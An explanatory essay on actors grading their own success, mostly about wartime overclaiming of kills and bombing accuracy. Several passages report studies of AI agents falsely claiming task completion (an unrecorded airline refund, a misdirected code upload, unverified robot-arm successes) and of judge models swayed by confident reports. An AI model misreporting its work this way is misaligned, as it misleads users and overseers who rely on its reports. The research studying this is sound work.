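# When the acting system also grades its own success

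## What it means for an actor to grade its own success

An actor grades its own success when it judges whether its action worked. Bomber crews do this when they report the ships they have sunk, and AI programs do it when they report that software is finished. People and machines that grade themselves tend to report more success than they had, often without lying. Much of the evidence comes from wars, because the other side's records sometimes become available afterwards. More of it now comes from experiments in which AI models carry out long tasks and then describe the results to someone who did not watch.

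An air battle off Formosa, now Taiwan, in October 1944 is an example of an actor grading its own success. On three successive nights, about thirty planes of the T Attack Force, a Japanese unit trained to fly in darkness and storms, went out against American aircraft carriers and their escorts. Tokyo then announced that its forces had sunk twelve ships of cruiser size or larger and destroyed another twenty-three in other ways, and gave the unit most of the credit. Meanwhile, the head of the Japanese fleet ordered an all-out pursuit of the supposedly beaten enemy. Kiyohide Shima, one of the admirals who sailed, decided that the pilots' claims were wildly inflated and turned back. The commander of the unit's air fleet recounted in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1952) that he learned only after the war that just two American cruisers had suffered serious damage. Naval History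 and Heritage Command's *H-038-2* identifies them as the *Canberra* and the *Houston*, and reports that both survived under tow.

The *actor*, or acting system, is the person, unit, machine or AI model whose action is being judged, here the bomber crews. The *outcome* is what happened to the ships, and the *report* is what the crews said had happened. The *assessor* is whoever or whatever decides whether the action succeeded. At Formosa the crews were also the assessors, since the officers above them mostly added up the crews' reports. *Ground truth* is the best available record of the outcome that does not rely on the actor's report, in this case the US Navy's knowledge of which of its ships were still afloat. When nobody can observe the outcome directly, an assessor may use a *proxy signal*, an observable sign that substitutes for it, such as the flash of a Patriot missile's warhead near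 its target.

### The same roles in AI

Most AI actors in this field are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text one fragment at a time. Its developers have then trained it further to follow instructions. An *AI agent* is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or move a robot's arm, and ordinary software runs the command and sends back the result. The model then writes its next command, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing message, which is the report.

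A *judge model* is a language model used to score or approve an output, either its own or another model's. A *reward model* also gives scores, but a training procedure uses them to make a second model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. A judge model's mistake lets one bad output through, while a reward model's mistake can affect everything the second model does afterwards.

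A *software test* is a small program that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing tests can look like proof of success even when the task has failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done." The request it was supposed to complete drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded the changes somewhere else. The tests didn't catch this mistake because they checked only the code.

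### How close the assessor stands to the actor

In the closest case, the same system acts and assesses whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, while the airline's database has no record of either.

A little further off stands a colleague or, for an AI model, a second copy of the same model. The copy has had the same training and presumably has many of the same blind spots. What it lacks is the history of having done the work, and that alone can make a difference. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, had AI agents operate robot arms and compared each claim of completion with the physical result, which the agents never learned. One agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-6 Astra. The researchers took its false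 claims and showed the last camera images to the same model in a fresh conversation. The model recognised the failure in 80.9% of them, from images that the agent already had when it claimed success. (The related tendency of a model to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own goes by the name *self-attribution bias*, from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*.)

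The actor's own organisation can also struggle to correct the actor's claims. The air fleet commander at Formosa had not flown the missions, and he distrusted the airmen's figures as soon as he read them. From a statistical study of earlier claims, he estimated that about a third of these would prove real, but the true share was under a tenth. The airmen described what they had seen and backed it with evidence, and he had no evidence to dispute their claims except where he could spot an obvious duplicate.

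An outsider who has to work from the actor's evidence may do little better than the actor at judging its success. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force reported that it had destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos. In 1971, the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials discounted such figures by about 30 percent, and that the past year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) answers that the discounts were arbitrary too (the intelligence agencies cut as much as 75 percent), and that the North imported 4,500 to 8,000 trucks a year and repaired damaged ones. Crews could honestly count the same truck twice if it was repaired and hit again, but repairs would have to account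 for a large share of the 20,000 trucks the Air Force claimed in the 1970–71 season alone. The critics had good reason to doubt the claims, but they had no count of wrecks to check them against.

Judge models have the same problem. Advani asked five of them to identify false reports of success in transcripts of customer-service agents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The agents' confident closing language swayed the judges whether or not the work had succeeded.

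A grader is most separate from the actor when it is an outsider with its own evidence. Several AI experiments use a *withheld test*, which the actor can neither see nor change. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a hidden program inspects a simulated scene and decides whether the robot did what the task required, but the agent never receives the result.

These arrangements mix two things that can change separately, who judges and whose evidence the judge uses. At Formosa, Japanese reconnaissance planes reported on 16 October that the damage to the American fleet was slight, and this finally persuaded the commander after his statistical discount had failed to. He was as close to the actor as before, but he had a new source of evidence.

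### Honest error, motivated error and deception

An *honest error* is a false claim that the actor makes because the evidence misled it. At night off Formosa, crews could mistake the flame of a ship's guns for a bomb hit. When several planes attacked one ship, each crew would report a ship. The same kind of double counting occurs in fighter pilots' claims of aircraft shot down. Even if three crews each accurately report the same burning cruiser, headquarters can add up the reports and count three cruisers.

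In a *motivated error*, the actor believes its claim, but its stake in the result has biased how it reads the evidence. The commander thought that airmen hoping for fame were inclined to see a destroyer as a cruiser and a cruiser as a battleship. In *deception*, the actor believes the action failed but reports success so that someone else will believe it succeeded. The commander accused his crews of exaggeration, but most of his explanation concerns darkness, poor training in recognising ships, and duplicated targets.

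The number of false claims is not enough to identify which of these was at work. Suppose that 80 attacks fail and the crews report 32 of them as successes. The count would be the same whether those 32 crews were dazzled by gunfire, wanted medals, or lied. Telling these cases apart takes other information, such as what the actor could see when it reported, whether false claims become more common when success brings a larger reward, or whether the actor's private notes differ from its report.

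Some AI research deliberately avoids inferring motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts work that its own record contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. The paper distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination, which is checked against the input or general knowledge; from sycophancy, in which a model echoes the user's opinion; and from experiments on strategic deception, which give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide.

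Advani's "false success" instead measures whether a claim of completion matches the state of the world. Its opposite is an "honest failure", in which the agent admits that it could not do the job. This measure and Smyth and colleagues' measure of overclaiming can give different results. An agent that skips half the files and says it read them all has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are right. An agent that performs every step it describes but gets a wrong result has reported a false success without misdescribing its work. *Overselling* is a useful word for the wider habit of making work look more complete or better verified than the agent's evidence allowed.

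### The overclaim ratio and how to read a claim

The *overclaim ratio* is the number of successes claimed divided by the number that occurred. A ratio of 1 means the totals agree. The ratio depends on what counts as success. If only sinking a ship counts, there were twelve claims at Formosa and no sinkings, so the ratio is undefined. If crippled ships also count, there were thirty-five claims and two successes, so the ratio is 17.5.

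Three quantities determine it. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *h* the share of successes that the actor reports as successes, and *f* the share of failures that it also reports as successes. Then:

- claims per attempt = *h* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)
- overclaim ratio = *h* + *f* × (1 − *s*) / *s*
- chance that a claimed success is real = *h* / overclaim ratio

Take 100 attacks of which 20 succeed, and an actor that reports success for 95% of the successes and 40% of the failures. It makes 19 true claims and 32 false ones, 51 in all. The ratio is 2.55, and a claimed success has a 37% chance of being real. Now keep those habits fixed and vary only how often the attacks work:

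| Real successes in 100 | True claims | False claims | All claims | Overclaim ratio | Chance a claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 8 | 84 | 1.05 | 90% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 | 1.35 | 70% |
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 2.55 | 37% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 38 | 42.75 | 8.55 | 11% |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | none | 0% |

The same reporting habits look almost accurate when success is common and badly wrong when it is rare, because rare success leaves more failures to misreport. Claimed successes also change much less than real ones. When real successes fall from 20 to 5, claims fall only from 51 to about 43, and an actor that never succeeds still claims 40.

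This is why a fixed discount, like the ones the Japanese commander and the Washington officials used, gives wrong estimates. Someone who had learned to divide this actor's claims by 2.55 would turn 43 claims into about 17 successes, when there were 5. A better correction calculates the true success rate from the claim rate *c* as (*c* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), but finding *h* and *f* requires ground truth on some sample of attempts.

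CodeActionBench reports how often AI agents succeeded and how often they claimed success, over 75 attempts each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 55 times. It claimed success on 54 of those attempts and on 3 of its 20 failures, so its ratio of claimed to actual successes was 1.04. Claude Opus 5, running in the researchers' own control software, succeeded 37 times. It claimed success on 36 of those attempts and on 13 of its 38 failures, for a ratio of 1.32. On tasks so hard that only one attempt in twenty succeeded, the ratios would be about 3.8 and 7.5 if each agent still claimed the same shares of its successes and failures as successes.

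An actor with a modest ratio can also be very poor at judging its failures. In the robot experiments of Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion. Its ratio was only about 1.35 because roughly 70% of its attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same ratio in CodeActionBench, though it claimed success in only 34% of its failed attempts. Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that individual claims are correct, since an actor that overlooks eight real successes and claims eight false ones still gets the total right.

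An agent's reporting habits may change between settings, so an *f* measured in one is at best a rough guide to another. GPT-6 Astra, running under Codex both times, claimed success on 15% of its failed attempts in CodeActionBench and 70.9% in RUIBench. The tasks and robot controls differed, and some failed attempts in CodeActionBench hit a time or step limit before the agent could claim anything.

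### Why favourable errors survive

Honest mistakes often don't cancel out, partly because researchers go looking for a coding error when it produces a ridiculous answer but not when the answer is plausible. In 2013, a student trying to replicate a five-year-old paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman found that Gelman had the sign of one variable wrong. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) reports Gelman's explanation that the results had seemed perfectly reasonable.

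Nuzzo calls this asymmetric attention and cites two studies that suggest its size. Observers in three molecular-biology laboratories found that scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment for 88% of the results that went against their expectations, and gave expected results little or no scrutiny. In an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, reporting errors that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant favoured the researchers' expectations more than 90% of the time.

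Rechecking only apparent failures can bias a previously unbiased count of successes. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and an observer misjudges a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures. The observer records 40 real successes and 10 false ones, so the ratio of claimed to actual successes is 1. The observer then rechecks every apparent failure, without error, but none of the apparent successes. This adds the 10 overlooked successes and keeps the 10 false ones, for a total of 60 claims. The ratio rises to 1.2, although no single judgment favoured success.

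For an AI agent, the structure of the work can have the same effect. An agent that judges it has failed can try again and observe the scene again, while one that judges it has succeeded stops. Bai and colleagues found that Codex made 92.1% of its false claims of completion without first taking another observation, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way. In CodeActionBench, nine combinations of model and control software together produced 74 false claims of success and 2 false claims of failure. Failures outnumbered successes by 491 to 184, but that explains only a little of the gap, because the agents misreported 15% of the failures and 1% of the successes.

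## How honest air crews claimed more victories than there were losses

On 21 August 1940, during the Battle of Britain, a member of Parliament asked how the Royal Air Force (RAF) verified its claims of German aircraft shot down, since the British and German figures were so far apart. Archibald Sinclair, the Secretary of State for Air, explained the procedure in an answer recorded in Hansard (1940), the record of parliamentary debates. He added that the pilots' reports tended to understate their successes. On 18 August, the RAF had claimed 144 German aircraft, but Germany had lost 69.

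Sinclair could not see the German records. The procedure he described was careful, but false claims could get through at almost every stage without anyone lying.

### From a falling aircraft to an official credit

A fighter pilot who hit an enemy aircraft seldom had time to watch it crash. G.R. McGregor, a Canadian flying from England in September 1940, described firing a long burst at a German fighter, seeing it catch fire and dive to earth, and going back to look for others. The Government of Canada's official history of its air force quotes his account and gives no reason to doubt it. But a smoking aircraft in a steep dive looked similar, and some of those aircraft levelled out lower down and flew home after the pilot who hit them had looked away.

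Pilots could also be wrong about what they were shooting at. Eleven days earlier, McGregor's squadron had attacked three British Blenheims in its first battle. The squadron leader recognised them and turned away, but the other pilots either didn't hear his radio order or didn't understand it. The British crews fired coloured flares to identify themselves, but the Canadians mistook the flares for gunfire and brought down two of the three planes.

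After a fight, an intelligence officer at the airfield questioned every pilot, and questioned some again if he had doubts. He could notice when two accounts contradicted each other, but he had little chance of finding a mistake that two pilots had both made, because he had not seen the fight and worked from their descriptions.

The RAF sorted claims into three categories. "Certainly destroyed" meant that someone had seen the aircraft hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or descend in flames. "Probably destroyed" meant that the aircraft left the fight in such a state that it must surely be lost, and "damaged" meant that it showed signs such as lost parts or stopped engines. Squadrons sent their numbers through two headquarters to the Air Ministry, which published only those "certainly destroyed". Only one of the signs that qualified, the crash, was the outcome itself. Flames were a proxy,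 and a pilot had to judge in a second or two how bad they were.

American fighter pilots also needed confirmation. The Albert F. Simpson Historical Research Center's *USAF Credits for the Destruction of Enemy Aircraft World War II* (1978) explains that the claimant's word alone was never enough, but that a fellow pilot on the same mission, a witness on the ground or gun-camera film could confirm the claim. The American air forces had no uniform rules, and the historians who later merged their lists settled doubtful cases in the claimant's favour, which raises any count of enemy losses based on those lists.

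Even when every credit is correct, the total can exceed the number of aircraft shot down. According to the US Air Force's *World War II Aerial Victory Credits*, two American fighter pilots who shared a victory usually got half a credit each, but every member of a night-fighter crew got a full one, so a single loss could produce two or three credits. In the First World War, the US Army's air service gave a full credit to everyone who shared a victory. It recorded 1,513 credits for 832 aircraft and balloons, or 1.82 credits for each, even assuming that all of them were actually destroyed.

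Wartime counts left out some real victories. RAF pilots who died in a fight could not claim the aircraft they had shot down in it. In Iceland, American fighter fire damaged a German bomber, and a search party found the wreck seventeen days later. No wartime order credited the victory, and it entered the official list only when Air Force historians found a record of it in the base's war diary.

Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's fighters in the Battle of Britain, thought that such omissions roughly cancelled out the false claims. In his wartime despatch, published in The London Gazette (1946), he conceded that two or more fighters sometimes fired at the same aircraft without knowing it. But he noted that some aircraft counted only as "probable" or "damaged" never got home, and concluded that the totals were perhaps not far out. He had no measurement of either error. German figures later showed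 that 1,733 aircraft were destroyed in the battle, against 2,692 claimed, so the false claims outnumbered the missed victories by 959.

### Several honest claims for one aircraft

The double counting that Dowding mentioned can greatly inflate the number of claims by itself. Suppose an air force loses 10 aircraft, 3 attackers fired on each, and each attacker claims the aircraft with probability 0.6. The expected number of claims is 10 × 3 × 0.6 = 18, an overclaim ratio of 1.8, even though every claim is honest and concerns an aircraft that was actually lost.

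If the three attackers decide independently whether to claim a given aircraft, the chance that none of them does is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. On average, then, 0.64 of the 10 aircraft get no claims, 2.88 get one, 4.32 get two and 2.16 get three. An intelligence officer who matched up every duplicate would count 9.36 losses, slightly too few. He would have to know that two pilots describing a burning bomber over Kent at about one o'clock meant the same bomber. The RAF's procedure made this harder, because each station questioned its own pilots and squadrons passed numbers upwards. If pilots from two squadrons hit one bomber, headquarters could easily receive reports of two victories.

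When several crews may claim the same aircraft, the expected number of claims is the number of losses times the average number of attackers per lost aircraft times the chance that each attacker claims it. Crowded battles should therefore produce more claims per loss than small ones, and in 1940 they did. Hansard's *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses* gives the figures that Philip Noel-Baker, Secretary of State for Air after the war, presented to Parliament from German records. In the opening weeks the RAF claimed 188 aircraft and Germany lost 192. During the mass daylight attacks on London in September, the RAF claimed 846 and Germany lost 435, a ratio of 1.94 claims per loss. In October, when the Germans mostly sent fighter-bombers, the ratio fell to 0.80. Noel-Baker pointed to the size of the forces and the intensity of the fighting.

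Crews also claim aircraft that got away. Suppose that in the same imaginary battle, 3 attackers fire on each of 30 other aircraft, all of which return safely, and that each attacker has a one in ten chance of wrongly believing the target was shot down. That adds 9 claims to the 18 and raises the ratio to 2.7.

### Why bomber gunners did worse

American heavy bombers flew over Europe in tight formations so that their gunners could protect one another, but this meant that many gunners fired at the same fighter. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, describes an attack by 69 of these bombers on the French city of Lille on 9 October 1942. With an average of six gunnery positions each, the bombers would have had about 400 in total. British intelligence believed that no more than 60 German fighters could have intercepted them. The gunners claimed 56 fighters destroyed,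 26 probably destroyed and 20 damaged, a total of 102. German records list one fighter destroyed in the action, none damaged, and one other loss that day that the bombers might have caused indirectly.

The official history attributes most of the overclaiming to duplication, and estimates that a single falling fighter might be counted a dozen times in the final report. But a dozen claims for each of the two losses would account for only 24 of the 56 claims, so at least some of the other 32 must have been for fighters that escaped. A fighter diving away after an attack can look much like one that is going down, and a gunner can't follow it to check because his bomber has to stay in formation.

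As late as August 1942, the training manual for the officers who questioned the crews did not include asking whether other bombers had been firing at the same fighter. After the Lille raid, the bomber command revised its procedures, and within about two weeks it had cut its claim from 56 fighters destroyed to 25. But it raised the "probable" and "damaged" figures by more, so the total rose from 102 to 107.

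Stricter definitions followed in January 1943. Flames had to envelop a fighter completely, not just come from the engine, and a wing had to come off whole. The command knew from its own aircraft that a badly damaged plane could get home. It applied the new rules to all its earlier claims, which cut the number of fighters listed as destroyed from 223 to 89 and raised the number of "probables" from 88 to 140. For the two missions with the most important claims, Lille and a December raid on Romilly-sur-Seine, 42 claims of destruction survived the review. The Germans had lost three to seven fighters, so there were still 6 to 14 claims for each actual loss. The new rules required better signs of destruction, but the command still relied on the gunners to report them.

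Crews gained a reputation for being more careful about their claims. In one story, described in the official history as probably apocryphal, a gunner sees a fighter blow up a hundred yards away and declines to claim it because he didn't see it crash. Yet on 18 March 1943, gunners on a raid against the Vegesack shipyard claimed 52 fighters destroyed, 20 probably destroyed and 23 damaged, although probably no more than 50 or 60 had intercepted them.

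Wishful thinking also played some part. A gunner could expect a decoration for his first victory, and everyone from the crews to headquarters in Washington wanted to show that bombers could operate by day. Headquarters treated Lille as convincing evidence that bombers in close formation didn't need a fighter escort. But duplication on this scale would have inflated the totals even without wishful thinking, and the official history attributes the mistakes mainly to an honest failure to solve a very hard reporting problem.

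The Americans lost 16 bombers over Bremen on 17 April 1943 and claimed to have destroyed 62 German fighters. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Germans lost five fighters to enemy action and three to other causes. The crews believed they had destroyed almost four fighters for each bomber they lost, but the actual ratio was at most one fighter for every two bombers.

### The same comparison across several battles

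| Battle | Who made the claims | Claimed destroyed | Recorded losses | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 18 August 1940 | RAF | 144 | 69 | 2.1 |
| Britain, 18 August 1940 | German air force | 147 | 68 | 2.2 |
| Britain, 15 September 1940 | RAF | 185 | 60 | 3.1 |
| Whole Battle of Britain | RAF | 2,692 | 1,733 | 1.6 |
| Northern Europe, mainly France, June–December 1941 | RAF fighters | 711 | about 103 | 6.9 |
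| Lille, 9 October 1942 | US bomber gunners | 56 | 1–2 | 28–56 |
| Wilhelmshaven, 27 January 1943 | US bomber gunners | 22 | 7–9 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Bremen, 17 April 1943 | US bomber gunners | 62 | 5–8 | 7.8–12.4 |

Percentages in popular accounts of these battles are often wrong. On 18 August 1940, about half of each side's claims were surplus, which means each side overstated the other's losses by more than 100%, not by the 50% that some accounts state. The counts also vary. For Bremen, the American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 52* gives 65 claims where the official history has 62, and some accounts put the German losses at two, which would raise the ratio of claims to losses above 30.

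### Over friendly ground and over enemy ground

The RAF's ratio of claimed victories to actual German losses was more than four times higher over northern Europe in 1941 than in the Battle of Britain. One difference is that aircraft shot down over England often left wrecks that the British could count, while those shot down over France fell in German-held territory. But the procedure that Sinclair described to Parliament relied on pilots' reports and did not include counting wrecks, and many aircraft fell into the sea. On the heaviest days over England, the RAF still claimed two or three times the real number.

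Distance from home also changed what happened to damaged aircraft. A German plane with a failing engine over Kent had to cross the Channel to survive, but over France it could land in a field or at its own base. An honest report of the same hit was therefore more likely to mean a real loss over Kent in 1940 than over France in 1941. British pilots over France also had to save fuel for the flight home, which gave them less time to watch an aircraft fall.

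The Germans had to fight if they wanted to bomb England in daylight, but over France they could refuse. *Blockade*, a chapter of the official British history, describes how the RAF began sending bombers with its fighters, partly as bait, and how German fighters sometimes ignored them. Between December 1940 and mid-June 1941, British pilots completed just over a hundred smaller fighter patrols and saw German aircraft in the air only twenty-six times. Real victories were therefore scarce, which by itself raises the ratio of claimed victories to actual losses.

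The purpose of the fighting also differed. Over France, the RAF's stated aim was to shoot down German aircraft and force the enemy on to the defensive, so pilots' claims became a measure of whether the campaign was working. From June to December 1941 the RAF lost 411 fighters, while the two German fighter wings that did most of the fighting lost about 103. The RAF was therefore losing about four fighters for each one it destroyed, but its pilots claimed 711 victories, which made the campaign look like a clear success.

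The two campaigns differ in so many ways that the gap between their ratios can't measure how much it helps to have the wrecks on one's own side.

### A witness from the same flight

The rule for German pilots looks tougher. Someone else had to have seen the enemy aircraft destroyed or its pilot bail out, unless a gun camera had filmed it. Without this evidence, the claim was supposed to remain a "probable" and not count towards the pilot's score. The witness could be on the ground, but could also be another pilot in the squadron or the claimant's own wingman.

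A wingman can catch an invented victory if he is willing to contradict his leader, but he is much less useful for catching an honest mistake. He sees the fight from nearly the same place and has the same reasons to look away, so if one of them mistakes a diving aircraft for one that is crashing, the other probably will too. Wingmen also do not prevent double counting, because two pilots from different units who fired at the same bomber could each bring a truthful witness.

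Wartime microfilms that became public in the 1990s show that German authorities confirmed about 90% of the claims submitted to them, until the system broke down in 1945. Some pilots regularly submitted claims without a witness, and the authorities confirmed some of these claims, particularly if the pilot had an established record. The rules did not allow shared victories, but the authorities sometimes credited two pilots with the same aircraft.

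A 90% confirmation rate limits how much the review can have reduced overclaiming. If claims were twice the real losses, the confirmed total would still be 1.8 times the losses, even if every rejected claim was false. To correct the record, reviewers would have had to identify and reject the false half of the claims. The high rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were lax, though, because pilots who knew the rule might have held back their weaker claims, leaving little to reject.

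The Belgian air service in the First World War had a stricter rule for confirming victories. The enemy aircraft had to fall within friendly lines or ground troops had to see it fall, and a fellow pilot's word didn't count. Unconfirmed claims came to outnumber official victories. By not accepting airmen's word, the service no doubt rejected some real victories.

### Cutting every claim by the same fraction

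Staff officers who distrusted their own side's claims could also reduce the total without changing individual reports. Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence department for the Soviet Union, did this with claims of destroyed tanks. According to figures assembled by Panzerworld, a website on German armoured forces, the department cut the army's claims by 20% for most of 1942, 35% from December 1942 and 50% from July 1943. It later extended the 50% cut back to December 1942. Its final cuts for 1944 were mostly 20%. The cuts allowed for double counting and for tanks that the Soviets recovered and repaired.

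| Year | Tanks and assault guns claimed | After the discount | Soviet losses | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 21,367 | 16,200 | 15,100 | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| 1943 | 37,164 | 18,580 | 23,500 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1944 | 32,257 | 23,519 | 23,700 | 1.36 | 0.99 |

For 1942 and 1944 the results are very good, considering that the department could not inspect the other side's books. The figures for 1943 show how much depends on picking the right fraction. Halving the claims made the year's total 21% too low. Yet for the weeks of the Battle of Kursk, from 5 July to 31 August, halving was not enough. German units reported 16,251 tanks destroyed, which the discount reduced to about 8,125, and the Soviets lost 6,064. (The claims cover the whole Eastern Front and the losses only the operations around Kursk, so part of that excess may be real tanks destroyed elsewhere.)

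Discounting all claims by the same fraction corrects only the total, even if the fraction is right. Suppose two units each claim 40 tanks, but one destroyed 35 and the other 5. Halving the 80 claims gives the correct total of 40, but credits each unit with 20. A commander using those figures couldn't tell which unit's methods worked and which unit's hardly did. The discount also doesn't show which claims were false, so nobody learns which kinds of evidence to stop accepting. Learning that requires comparing individual claims with individual losses, as investigators on the ground later did with some tank claims.

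### How far to trust the losers' records

All these ratios depend on the losing side having counted its own losses properly. There is some reason to think the German air force did. The American history's figures come from returns that the German air force compiled to work out how many replacement aircraft it needed, so a unit that hid its losses would have received too few replacements.

During the Battle of Britain, the German High Command's public communiqués admitted 896 aircraft lost, while its own records showed 1,733. Airminded's *Incompletely sceptical* reports that for 7 September 1940, Germany announced losing 26 aircraft and destroying 94, while Britain announced losing 22 and destroying 99. Each side therefore claimed about four times as many aircraft as the other admitted losing, but either admission may have been incomplete.

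Internal records are also uncertain. They don't always give the cause of a loss, so the German losses could be one or two for Lille and five to eight for Bremen. The figure of 103 for 1941 covers only the RAF's two main opponents. If the true number was twice that, the ratio of claims to losses would fall from 6.9 to about 3.5, still much worse than over England. The table Noel-Baker gave Parliament also contains a slip. It lists 430 German aircraft destroyed in mid-August 1940, but the phases add up to his total of 1,733 only if the number is 403.

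The definition of a loss can make bad claims look accurate. Many accounts say the British lost 493 tanks in Operation Goodwood, an attack in Normandy in July 1944, and German claims seem to match. Panzerworld traces that number to daily reports of tanks not ready for combat. Someone had added the daily figures together, so a tank that spent three days in a workshop counted three times. The British had written off only about 150.

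## When a sign of having acted is counted as success: night bombing and the Patriot missile

A gunner who wrongly claimed to have shot down a German fighter had usually at least seen it dive, but a British bomber crew over Germany at night often could not see its target. The crew knew that it had flown the planned headings for the planned time and dropped its bombs, and it saw flashes and fires below. It reported attacking the target, and headquarters counted the attack as having reached it.

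The flashes and fires were proxy signals, and poor ones, because bombs explode and start fires wherever they fall. A sign of success is informative only if it appears less often when the action fails. Suppose an actor sees the sign, and claims success, after 95% of its successes and also after 95% of its failures. It will make 95 claims in 100 attempts whether 80 of them succeed or only 5, so its claims show how often it acted and nothing about how often it succeeded. (An AI agent relies on a similar sign when it reports success because a command ran without an error.)

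### How night crews lost their way

By 1941 the RAF's Bomber Command flew mostly at night because its daytime losses had been too heavy. Its navigators relied largely on dead reckoning, which means calculating the aircraft's position from its speed, heading and time flown, with an allowance for the wind. If the wind differs from the forecast by 15 miles an hour, the aircraft can be 45 miles from its calculated position after three hours.

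A navigator could correct the error by getting a fix, a separate measurement of position from a landmark, the stars or radio bearings. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes a study of 178 flights from 1941. The navigator got no fix on 61% of them and only one on 23.5%. The radio fixes were off by about 21 miles on average.

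On the night of 1 October 1941, Bomber Command set out to bomb Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, in south-west Germany. *The Making of Bombing Strategy*, a chapter of the British official history, cites an intelligence minute reporting its bombers over 27 other towns, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in the east.

Meanwhile, planners used the crews' claims to forecast what bombing could do. In April 1941, Air Ministry staff proposed to cut off the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, by bombing its railway yards on moonlit nights. They assumed that 80 of every 120 aircraft sent to a yard would attack it, and that about 100 of their 600 high-explosive bombs would hit. They considered these figures conservative because crews had recently claimed that 80% of aircraft attacked their main target, and that 27% of the bombs in one moonlit raid hit the target area. In July, the plan became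 Bomber Command's orders.

### What 633 photographs showed

Lord Cherwell, the scientific adviser to Prime Minister Winston Churchill, ordered a check. He gave the job to David Bensusan Butt, a member of the War Cabinet's secretariat, who reported on 18 August 1941.

Neither man worked for the air force, which had a large stake in the answer. The Air Staff wanted 4,000 heavy bombers, and ministers were reluctant to commit so much to one way of winning the war. Such inaccurate bombing required an enormous force, but the air force might not have got the aircraft if it had admitted the inaccuracy. *The Making of Bombing Strategy* suggests that this risk may have kept the Air Staff committed to precise night attacks for longer than it really thought worthwhile. Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had estimated in October 1940 that only one in three aircraft attacked the main target on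 shorter flights, and one in five on longer ones.

Some bombers had begun to carry cameras, which photographed the ground by the light of a flare. Butt examined 633 of these photographs, taken on more than 500 flights in June and July 1941, together with the written summaries of the raids. For each flight recorded as having attacked its target, he compared the ground in the photograph with where the crew believed they had been. He counted the attack as successful if the aircraft had come within five miles of the target.

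| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles | Recorded attacks for each one within five miles |
|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 | 15 |

The last column is the overclaim ratio, assuming that every crew that got within five miles also claimed an attack. The ratio rises steeply where the target was hard to find, as expected when successes are rare. Butt's test was also very generous. A circle five miles in radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the "successful" crews would have dropped their bombs in open country.

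The crews of about a third of the aircraft sent out did not claim to have attacked their target, which suggests that many crews admitted failure when they knew about it. One Canadian pilot who flew to Dortmund in April 1942 claimed only that his "bombs dropped over Germany". Of every 100 aircraft, about 67 claimed an attack, of which about 22 had come within five miles of the target and 45 had not. If none of the other 33 had come that close, crews reported 45 of 78 failures, or about 58%, as attacks.

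Butt's figure for the Ruhr meant that the railway plan could not work as intended. If only a tenth of the 80 aircraft came within five miles of a yard, they would carry about 60 high-explosive bombs. Even if those crews aimed as well as the planners expected, about 10 bombs would hit the yard instead of 100. More crews would have found the yard in moonlight, but the planners had assumed that all 80 would find it.

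### How Bomber Command responded

Peirse did not believe the figures and pencilled on the report that at this rate his force could not have hoped to cause the damage it was known to have caused. But the RAF had little reliable knowledge of that damage. In a lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2013), the historian Richard Overy quotes a senior RAF commander who later described the evidence as "travellers' tales".

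Roderick Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, objected that a crew might have attacked the right place even if its photograph did not show the target. He could easily have been right about a single photograph, but Butt required only that a photograph show somewhere within five miles of the target.

Robert Saundby, Peirse's senior staff officer, argued more convincingly that the sample was unfair. He said the weather had been unusually bad, the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over the command in 1942, later thought the commanders had given them to their best crews. The size of the sample mattered little for the overall result. With 500 flights chosen at random and a true share of one in three, chance would rarely move the result by more than about four percentage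 points. A biased choice of crews or nights could move it much further, however large the sample.

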